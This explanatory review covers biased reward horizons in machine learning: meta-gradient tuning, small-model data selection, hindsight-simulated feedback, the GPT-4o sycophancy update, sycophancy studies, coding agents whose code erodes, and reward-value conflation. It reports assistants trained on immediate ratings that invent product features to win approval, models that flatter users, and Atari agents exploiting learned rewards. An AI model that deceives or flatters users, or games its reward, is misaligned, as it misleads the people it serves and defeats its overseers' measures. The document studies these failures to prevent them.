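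The drawback is the variance of the estimate. In a small language-modelling test, the variance fell at first as the number of segments per sequence increased, then rose in proportion to that number. Running more copies reduces the variance but takes more computing. Adding the exact gradient from the latest segment, which is possible when the loss is differentiable, cut the variance by a factor of 10 to 100.

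Lengthening the segments is a less predictable remedy. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) studied tuners that adjust the settings of reinforcement learning agents. A setting affects what the agent learns, and therefore how it acts and what data it collects next. Most tuning algorithms leave out the correction for this, which biases the gradient. Vuorio and colleagues see no reason in theory for the bias to shrink steadily as segments get longer, so a developer could double the look-ahead and get a less accurate gradient. Including the correction led to better settings in their experiments but increased the variance, eventually beyond that of an evolution strategy. Over long horizons, none of the methods they compared was good enough to tune complex sets of settings.

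### How much removing the bias helps

Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) measured the benefit of tuning settings over the full training run in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*. Their main comparison was between two tuners that used exact gradients. One calculated them over the previous 5 steps, and the other over the whole run. To limit the computing the second tuner needed, they shortened the runs to 200 steps on three small regression datasets and 1,000 steps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The full-run tuner still needed 30 to 50 times as much computing as the 5-step one, because it restarted training after every update to the settings.

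On the regression datasets, the longer horizon roughly halved the average test error for UCI Energy and UCI Power and cut it by more than a third for Kin8nm. On Fashion-MNIST, the average test loss was about 0.45 with either horizon. Clarke and colleagues speculate that the simpler datasets behave more like the noisy quadratic, while on harder ones the tuner gets stuck at similarly good settings whichever horizon it uses. Four datasets are too few to confirm this explanation.

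Tuning over a longer horizon can give worse results when computing time is limited. On UCI Energy with the original run length of 4,000 steps, the full-horizon tuner made 30 updates and reached a median error of about 6. The short-horizon tuner made 400 updates in a single run and reached 0.34, with about a thirtieth of the computing. More updates would probably have helped the full-horizon tuner, but few developers would be willing to use that much computing.

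Two differences between the experiments help explain why these results seem to conflict with the thousandfold gap that Wu and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues pushed their tuners to the optimum of the short objective and reported training loss, whereas Clarke and colleagues made modest updates from random starting points, many of them bad, and reported test loss. When the starting settings are poor enough, a biased tuner can improve on them a great deal before the bias matters. On Fashion-MNIST, the approximate version of Clarke and colleagues' method slightly outperformed the exact one at the same short horizon. They suspect that its noisier updates kept it from converging on the short-horizon optimum.

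Long unrolls have since become practical for much larger models. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes gradients through the training of models with up to 2 billion parameters, and uses such gradients to select training data and to set a separate learning rate for every step. The method required first modifying the training procedure so that small changes in the settings had predictable effects.

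Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used the same approach to decide how much each training example should count. In one experiment, they trained a reward model, the component of RLHF that predicts human preferences, on 155,577 comparisons from users of the Arena platform. They adjusted the example weights to lower the model's loss on a smaller, more trustworthy set of comparisons about science, mathematics and coding. The loss on comparisons held back for testing was 15% lower than when all examples had equal weight.

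Driss and colleagues traced the effect of the data weights through the whole training run, a tenth of it or a twentieth, depending on the experiment. Splitting the run into 20 segments cuts the computation for each update by a factor of 20. Performance fell significantly when they shortened the segments to only a few steps, which they think may partly explain why some earlier attempts at weighting data failed. At least for this task, a developer may be able to avoid most of the harm from a short horizon without tracing the effect of the weights through the whole run.

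### Small runs as a guide to pretraining data

Companies that build large language models face a similar choice before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They must decide how strictly to filter the text, how many near-duplicates to remove and how to mix the sources. Data teams usually train small models on each candidate dataset and recommend the dataset that gives the lowest loss. These trials are also shorter than the full run. At a common ratio of 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a 125-million-parameter model trains on 2.5 billion tokens, and a one-billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion.

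Small models can rank training data recipes differently from larger ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 recipes on small models with 70 to 125 million parameters and on larger ones with up to a billion. They tuned the larger models' settings separately for each recipe, since a company would normally tune its final run to its data. When the small models used standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. A correlation of 0.75 means that roughly one pair of recipes in five is in the wrong order.

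Wang and colleagues found that if a company took the few recipes that looked best on small models, tested them at full size and kept the winner, the winner's loss could still be more than 0.25 higher than that of the best recipe available. On many individual types of text and benchmark tasks, the correlation between small-model and full-size results was close to zero or negative.

Many of the errors come from using the same settings for every data recipe, which researchers usually regard as the fair way to compare them. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public dataset called DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original gave the better model at one learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. Both rates were typical choices, so a data team would have recommended whichever dataset suited its default learning rate.

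They correct this by training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The rank correlation with the large, tuned models then rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model they tested. At a correlation of 0.92, roughly one pair in eight is still in the wrong order.

The reasoning starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the change in loss on the validation text (text kept aside for evaluation) is approximately

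−η · (alignment) + (η²/2) · (curvature term).

The alignment term measures how much a step that lowers the loss on the training data also lowers it on the validation text. The curvature term depends on how sharply the loss bends along that step. At ordinary learning rates, the curvature term can reverse the order of two datasets, but at very low rates it almost vanishes. For a simplified type of network, Wang and colleagues prove that training wide enough networks at a low enough learning rate ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would.

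A tiny learning rate, which was the mistake in Wu and colleagues' experiments, is the remedy here because the developer doesn't carry it over to the full run. Wu and colleagues' tuners did carry it over, and it was too low to make progress in shallow directions. Wang and colleagues carry over only the choice of data and tune the learning rate again for the large model. The small models end up badly trained, but the developer needs them only to rank the recipes.

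The comparison covered only models of up to a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems have, because each model needed its own tuning. Even so, the study took more than 20,000 training runs. Wang and colleagues also trained on each text only once. Developers who repeat scarce data several times, or change the mixture during training, would need a different kind of trial, because a small sample doesn't reproduce the repetition in the full run.

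## What goes wrong when a system is rated before the consequences arrive?

The loss after 100 training steps accurately measures the network at step 100, even when it poorly predicts performance at step 20,000. A user's rating at the end of a chat, by contrast, is partly a prediction of how things will turn out, and the chat itself influences that prediction. A system that learns from such ratings can therefore score higher by improving outcomes or by making people expect better outcomes than they will get.

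### How a chat can raise its own rating

Liang and colleagues set out the problem formally. Let s be the state of the world when a chat ends, including facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and let z be the customer's state of mind at that moment. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect afterwards, meaning the discounted sum of rewards if the world is in state s and she makes her choices on the basis of z. She doesn't know s for certain, so she has beliefs about it, b(s | z), which depend on what she has just heard. Two values follow, each a sum over the possible states s:

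foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) · EU(s, z)

P is a world model, a system that predicts outcomes from the information w. If the outcome has happened and everyone can see it, P assigns all its probability to the true state. The customer's state of mind z appears in both formulas because it determines what she buys. In the foresight value, z also determines what she thinks she has bought, which a chat can change even though the television stays the same.

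Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the only set in stock lacks 8K. Buying it is worth −1 to her, buying nothing is worth 0, and a suitable set would have been worth 1. If the assistant admits that the set lacks 8K, she buys nothing, and both the value she expects (her foresight value) and the value she gets are 0. If it claims that the set has 8K and she is 90% convinced, she buys it. Her foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the purchase is worth −1. Training on her rating at the time of purchase would reinforce the false claim.

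Replies that raise expectations get higher ratings, so training makes them more common even without any intention to deceive. Liang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people or systems optimise for it. In the resulting behaviour, which they call "positive illusion", the assistant exaggerates or invents good features and plays down bad ones.

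### Asking for the rating after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues don't wait for real customers to discover that they bought the wrong television. They simulate the discovery instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), collects each training comparison as follows:

1. A large language model plays a customer with a fixed requirement and talks to the chatbots of two online stores.
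2. After each chat, the simulated customer reasons about what it has heard and picks one of three products or none.
3. The world model works out the result, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The simulated customer, now knowing both the chats and the results, chooses the store whose service was more satisfactory.

The assistant then learns from these choices exactly as it would from ordinary comparisons. Only the moment at which the evaluator judges has changed.

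The world model must not have access to the chat, so its prompt leaves it out. In the television example, suppose unreliable product data makes the world model wrongly report 8K a fifth of the time. The false claim then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, still worse than the 0 for admitting the truth. But if the prompt included the chat and the world model accepted the assistant's claim as readily as the customer did, the false claim would earn 0.8 again. A developer can tolerate a fair amount of error in the world model as long as the assistant can't influence it.

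This protection is incomplete. An assistant can't create errors in a world model that never reads its replies, but over a long training run it could learn to benefit from existing errors. If the world model wrongly reports that every television of one brand has 8K, recommending that brand will earn a high score.

### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the method on three advice tasks, covering purchases, restaurants and online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In each conversation, the customer chose among three options, each with eight features. The assistant could see which features were present, absent or unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them.

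The researchers trained two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the assistants, using two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual RLHF method, in which a reward model scores new replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and adjusts the assistant to favour the better reply in each recorded comparison.

With end-of-chat feedback, ratings rose during training while true utility fell. When Llama-2-7B was trained with PPO to give shopping advice, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought a product that failed their requirement. With DPO, the rating was 0.95 and the utility was −0.51. The gap was probably wider under PPO because PPO keeps generating new replies, and can find false claims that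 the reward model scores highly even if they were not in the original data.

Hindsight feedback raised true utility to 0.18 with both algorithms. Ratings were lower, at 0.41 for PPO and 0.35 for DPO, but they now rose with utility. The quality of the world model made only a modest difference. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter one, utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12.

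The effects also spread beyond shopping. Before the shopping training, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 for avoiding made-up answers on TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness. It averaged 0.43 after training with end-of-chat feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, another test of made-up answers, accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 with end-of-chat feedback and barely changed with hindsight feedback. These are small changes in small models, but they suggest that an assistant that learns to overstate on one subject may also do so on others.

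The other half of the 200 participants in the shopping study used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on hindsight feedback. Both versions were trained with DPO.

| Average result | Trained on end-of-chat feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
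| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two assistants by their ratings at the end of the chat would have seen a gap of only 0.05, which chance alone could easily produce with about 100 people in each group. The company would have had no reason to reject the assistant whose customers were worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

Customers who gave the hindsight-trained assistant higher ratings at the end of the chat tended to have made better purchases. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship between ratings and purchase quality among customers of the other assistant. Training on the early rating had apparently made it much less useful, so a developer can't assume that a proxy that works before training will still work afterwards.

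### How far the result extends

The raters in training were simulated, so the result depends on how well a language model imitates a customer. Liang and colleagues checked this on ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a model with a true agreement rate of 75% would still match the majority in all ten scenarios about once in 18 attempts. Agreement about televisions is also weak evidence that a language model can predict how people will feel about advice on a divorce.

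The participants were real people making hypothetical purchases to meet a requirement the researchers assigned, and they typically finished in about five minutes. The study is strong evidence that people change their ratings when they learn that an assistant misled them, but weaker evidence about how they would feel after living with a product for a year.

Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because the outcome takes one step and depends on a fact that somebody already knows. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. Their own theorem makes the difficulty clear. If the evaluator sees N steps of the future, and rewards lie between a minimum r₁ and a maximum r₂, the comparison between two policies can be wrong by at most

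γᴺ⁺¹(r₂ − r₁)/(1 − γ).

This bound is close to the earlier one for an episode that ends too soon, and it shrinks just as slowly. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it falls below 1 only after about 458 steps of hindsight, and the simulation would have to be accurate for all of them.

Hindsight feedback also can't correct errors that the evaluator never learns about. In most of the experiments, the customer learned only about the product it had bought, a setup Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In one failure they report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no way of knowing that the cheaper model had them too. Showing the evaluator all three products, which they call oracle hindsight, would expose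 the error. In ordinary life, however, people rarely find out what would have happened if they had taken different advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a deployed assistant becoming too eager to please is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one who said ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication.

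In its first post, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback. A second post, published within days, gave more detail about the training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the "primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

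Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, the candid reply has the higher total when the weight on thumbs ratings is below 0.75. Above that, training favours flattery. A developer could raise the weight in several steps that look harmless and see the behaviour change only at the last one. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the problem.

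The weighting explanation fits the published facts better. OpenAI names a specific signal, describes what it displaced and says that the older mixture of signals had worked reasonably well. It does not say that the primary signal measured longer-term effects than the thumbs ratings did. If the primary signal also came from judgements of single replies, then a short-horizon signal was enough to limit the flattery, and the main fault was in how the signals were weighted.

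The speed of the discovery also counts against timescale as the whole explanation. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company concluded after two days of monitoring the launched model that something was wrong. A test for sycophancy could have caught the problem in an afternoon, but OpenAI had no such test in its launch process.

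Timing may still explain why users gave flattery a thumbs up. A user rates a reply just after reading it, when praise is pleasant and its harm hasn't yet appeared. The person who stopped taking medication could have been pleased with the conversation at first. OpenAI's small user trial had the same weakness, since it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns over a short period. The users liked the model, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' doubts.

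To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to compare ratings from the same users on the day of a conversation and some weeks later. If the later ratings still favoured the flattering replies, a longer horizon would not have helped. The company has published no such comparison. Georgetown Law lists other contributing causes that OpenAI staff have mentioned. One model designer said the update launched with a system message (the hidden instructions that precede each chat) that had unintended effects. The head of model behaviour said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback.

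### Approval and later benefit outside the laboratory

The pressure towards flattery affects more than one company's models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

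They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Half talked to a version that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version that did not. People in the first group were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

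Participants gave all these answers straight after the chat, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's relationships suffered, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. But it does show that a developer can sometimes detect a problem without waiting. Participants rated the flattering model higher on quality, yet those who used the other model were more willing to make amends. In such cases, asking a better question early may help as much as asking the same question later.

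*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes five studies with 3,075 participants. One study followed people for three weeks, using a sample that matched the US population. The flattering AI immediately gave people the kind of emotional support they usually associate with close friends and family. After three weeks, its users were almost as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to those friends and relatives, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives.

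When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among several styles of AI, most chose the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. A rating would reflect that feeling on the first day and probably on the twentieth, since the harm occurs in a different part of the user's life. People who enjoy their friendships less may not connect this with the chatbot, so even a late rating of the assistant could miss the harm, and a developer would have to ask about the friendships. Satisfaction with friendships is also self-reported, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the friendships deteriorate or people merely judge them by a new standard.

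Ordinary thumbs-up buttons sometimes collect both foresight and hindsight feedback, because some people return to a conversation after acting on its advice. Sharma and colleagues compared ratings from more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had chosen to rate. Conversations that might distort a user's judgement had above-average approval, but approval was far below average when the chat showed that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs.

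This looks like the drop in ratings in the shopping study, but the comparison is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues identified many of these cases from expressions of regret in the chat, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. They also could not know how the same users would have rated a different reply. Where users had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average, probably because most of them still saw nothing wrong.

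User approval doesn't carry over directly into a model's behaviour either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 possible replies to each. They then picked the best replies using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Increasing the number of replies to choose from barely changed how likely the selected reply was to weaken the user's judgement. This suggests that the preference model neither reproduced nor counteracted the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though the test conversations were deliberately extreme.

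Ratings of single conversations are especially likely to miss harm that builds up slowly. Anderson and colleagues cite families who describe weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, and who rarely blame a single disastrous reply. Each conversation could earn a good rating while the conversations together made the user worse off.

### Code that passes its tests

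Gradual harm is also a problem in programming, although there the early signal comes from automated tests. A program can pass every test today and still be so badly organised that adding a feature next month takes far longer than it should. If developers reward a coding agent only for passing the current tests, the reward doesn't account for that delay. Unlike in the case of the shopping customer, there is no forecast for the agent to inflate, because the tests measure only whether the program works now.

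Most benchmarks for coding agents can't detect this problem because they give the agent one complete specification and check the result once. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new requirement and must extend its own code from the stage before, so its earlier decisions affect its later work. The agent sees neither the tests nor future requirements, and it starts each stage with no memory of the previous conversation.

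In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to handle programs written in Python. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designs its first version around the details of Python can pass the first set of tests, but will have to rewrite much of the program later.

Orlanski and colleagues measured the decline in structure in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions, the named blocks of code that make up the program. Each function has a mass of

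C × √L,

where C is the number of independent paths through it and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with C above 10, divided by the total mass. A program with one function of 100 lines and 20 paths, and ten functions of 9 lines and 2 paths, has an erosion of 200/260, or about 0.77. Programmers generally find such code hard to change, because almost any new feature has to go through the one large function.

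Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, adding another near-identical pair of branches for each new option. No agent completed any problem without a mistake. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, but each stage includes all the tests from earlier stages, so one early error can count many times.

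The agents got worse at adding new features. They passed the core tests for the new feature in 64.6% of first stages but only 35.5% of last stages, while the average cost of a stage rose by a factor of 2.2. Bad structure is probably part of the reason, but later stages also involve larger programs and may require harder features, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Code written by people deteriorates too, though more slowly. In 473 public Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents, and rose over time in 53% of the projects. The comparison probably favors the human programmers, because many of these projects have had years of maintenance, whereas the agents started from nothing and were told only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software it needed.

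Orlanski and colleagues did not train any agents, so they can't show that rewarding test passes causes the decline. Agents may write tangled code because they learned from tangled code, or because nobody asked for anything better. When the researchers asked for better code by listing bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, so it could evidently write tidier code than it did by default. But for most of the models they tried this with, the code still deteriorated from stage to stage.

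The extra instructions made GPT-5.5's code tidier, but the share of stages at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and each stage cost about 11% more. A developer who chose between the two sets of instructions by test results would keep the set that produced less tidy code, even after as many as eight rounds of extension. Eight rounds may be too few for the benefits of good structure to outweigh its drawbacks. Or low erosion may be a poor measure of how easily an agent can extend a program, in which case rewarding it would replace one unreliable proxy with another.

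## What goes wrong when expected future benefit is paid out as present reward?

A developer who worries that a coding agent neglects later maintenance could reward it for tidy code at every step. Tidy code is useful mainly because it makes future work easier, so this rewards the agent before the benefit arrives. If training adds up rewards over many steps, the agent may get more reward by tidying forever than by finishing the program.

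Marklund and colleagues describe this fault as conflating reward with value. An optimiser that adds up value as if it were reward counts the same future benefit again at every step the system waits.

### A three-state example

Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a middle state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, M. In the first two states, the system can move or stay. Moving out of the common state succeeds with probability ε at each step. Moving from the middle state always leads to the goal, and from the goal the system always returns to the common state.

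Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. Under the intended policy, which is to keep moving, one round takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two. Each round earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Staying in the middle state earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

Now suppose the proxy gives the middle state a reward of 1 because it is promising, and is correct about the other two states.

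| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 1 |

The proxy makes staying in the middle state look almost five times as good as the intended policy. The goal gives 20 times as much reward as the middle state, but each visit to the goal requires a wait of about 100 steps. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the middle state would still make staying there look better than the intended policy.

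A system that looked less far ahead would do better. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, moving on to the goal still scores higher under the proxy than staying, because the reward of 20 arrives at the next step. Raising γ to 0.96 lengthens the effective horizon from 20 steps to 25 and makes staying score higher, so the best behaviour is replaced by the worst.

Marklund and colleagues define conflation more generally. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and shifting, it is a weighted average of the two:

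c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here c is a positive constant, k is any constant, and V* is the value of each state under the best policy. The weight β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. The example has no discounting, so V* subtracts the best policy's average reward from each reward to keep the sum finite. With V* set to 0 in the common state, it is about 18.6 in the middle state and 19.8 at the goal. The proxy in the table has a β of about 0.10, and staying becomes the best policy under the proxy once β exceeds about 0.06.

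Their first theorem states that, for any β* above 0, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy whose degree of conflation β is at least β* earns a true average of −1. The proof assumes M > 9/β*² and ε < β*/3, which is much stricter than necessary. At M = 20, it covers only proxies with β above 0.67.

### How learning from choices produces this reward

People often choose by what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 point per step. One clip shows a single step away from the treasure, and another shows two steps towards it. Many people would prefer the second clip, although it costs twice as much, because it makes progress. The researchers model a person's score for a clip as the "bootstrapped return",

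r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T),

which is the reward within the clip plus the value that the person expects from its last state onward.

The standard algorithm for learning from comparisons assumes that people judge each clip only by the sum of the rewards within it. Suppose a rater compares two one-step clips that start in the common state of the earlier example. The system stays there in the first clip and reaches the middle state in the second. The rater prefers the second because it ends one step from the goal. The algorithm attributes the preference to the middle state itself and, given enough data, sets that state's reward 18.6 higher than the common state's, even though the middle state's true reward is 1 lower.

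The second theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalises this. It assumes that raters choose by bootstrapped return with some random error, that each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and that a chain of comparisons links all the states. With unlimited data, the learned reward is then

r̂ = V + constant,

so the algorithm has learned value alone. Their third theorem applies this to the three-state example, assuming that raters estimate value correctly. The learned reward leads to a true average of −1 for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

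M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²).

At ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed 1.01. The trip to the goal is worth making only if M exceeds 1, so when ε is small the theorem covers almost every case where it is.

There is some evidence that people do choose this way. Knox and colleagues report that in an earlier study, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a model based on regret, which also takes account of where a clip ends, fitted real people's choices better than one based only on the rewards within each clip.

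Marklund and Van Roy propose learning reward and expected value as two separate functions. Two clips that end in the same state have the same value term, so a preference between them must come from the rewards along the way. They prove that the learned reward ranks long-run outcomes correctly even when the rater's expectations are wrong, such as when the rater thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. They assume that the rater expects the effects of any clip to fade eventually, so the proof does not cover choices with permanent consequences.

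### Evidence from arcade games

Marklund and colleagues take their main evidence from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Agents learned nine games without access to the score. Their reward came from a model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. The researchers then froze the most successful reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised the learned reward while the real score collapsed.

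This experiment produced the agent that stayed at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and kept accumulating learned reward. It sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed, which suggests that the model also rewarded near misses. Marklund and colleagues regard rewarding near misses as a different error.

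The games show that agents will loiter in promising states, but they are weaker evidence about why. Most of the comparisons came from a program that judged clips by their true score, without anticipating anything, and the frozen models probably learned from that program too. Ibarz and colleagues think the models were exploitable because they placed rewards at slightly wrong moments, an easy mistake when learning from whole clips. Some runs also automatically ranked an expert's clips above the agent's, so a model could have learned to reward the ladder just because experts climb it. So a learned reward can apparently resemble value even if no rater looks ahead.

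The runs with human raters are more direct evidence. Ibarz and colleagues told the raters to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the raters still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created "reward pits", where agents repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game's score doesn't penalise deaths, but the raters did, and the agent became passive.

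Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When they kept collecting comparisons during training, raters could mark down a loophole as soon as the agent used it often. This works well in a game where raters can see loitering within minutes, but would probably work less well where a delay builds up over months.

### Paying for changes in prospects

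Rewards that developers write by hand can have the same fault. Marklund and colleagues mention a boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same targets and never finished the lap. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a simulated bicycle that went in circles around its starting point because it earned reward for moving towards a goal but lost nothing for moving away.

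In Klassen's simplified version, each move has a reward of −1, and each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 together, so the bicycle can keep increasing its total reward by repeating them. If each move back also carries a penalty of 3, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method, potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a potential Φ, a number for how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′

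F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the discounted sum of these payments is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so the payments cannot change which policy is best.

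Suppose the middle state has a potential of 10, the common state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Entering the middle state from the common state gives a reward of 9.9, and each further step there gives a penalty of 0.1. If the agent stays forever, the penalties, discounted back to the moment of entry, add up to exactly 9.9.

Some shaping rewards in a loop can be positive even though the rewards cancel overall, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If the middle state's potential were −10, entering it would give a reward of −9.9 and each step of staying would give 0.1. The total would still be zero, but an optimiser that counted only a few steps could get the wrong answer.

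*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that for tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every end state. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) would reward the system for finishing in a promising position. With the potential set to zero there, potential-based shaping cannot make up for an episode that ends too early, because any reward for benefits expected after the end cancels out.

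Ng and colleagues also proved that if a reward added for moving between states does not follow their formula, and does not just rescale the original reward, it can change the best policy in some environment.

#### When the potential equals the true value

With Φ = V*, the reward becomes r + γV*(s′) − V*(s). Its average for each action is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. An optimiser that considers only the immediate reward can then act optimally, because that reward already reflects all the later consequences.

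The three-state example has no discounting, so the reward for expected future benefit is V*(s′) − V*(s). The best action therefore earns 0.19, the best policy's average reward, instead of zero.

| State | Average reward for moving | Reward for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.01 × 18.63 = 0.19 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 + 1.19 = 0.19 | −1 |
| Goal | 20 − 19.81 = 0.19 | not possible |

Knox and colleagues find it fairly harmless to mistake advantage for reward, while Marklund and colleagues find it dangerous to mistake value for reward. These findings are compatible because advantage rewards the system once for an improvement, whereas value keeps rewarding it for as long as it remains in the improved state.

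Which of the two an algorithm learns depends partly on what its reward model can represent. Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that reward depends only on the state, and Ibarz and colleagues also left the agent's actions out of their reward model. Such a reward is the same for arriving at the top of a ladder as for standing there. Knox and colleagues study functions of both state and action, which can represent advantage.

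(In its exact form, reward tweaking pays only for the part of future value that the lower discount factor removes, so the total is right at that discount factor and too high at a longer horizon.)

#### When the potential is only an estimate

Developers rarely know V*, so they estimate it. In one experiment that Klassen presents, an agent crosses a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left.

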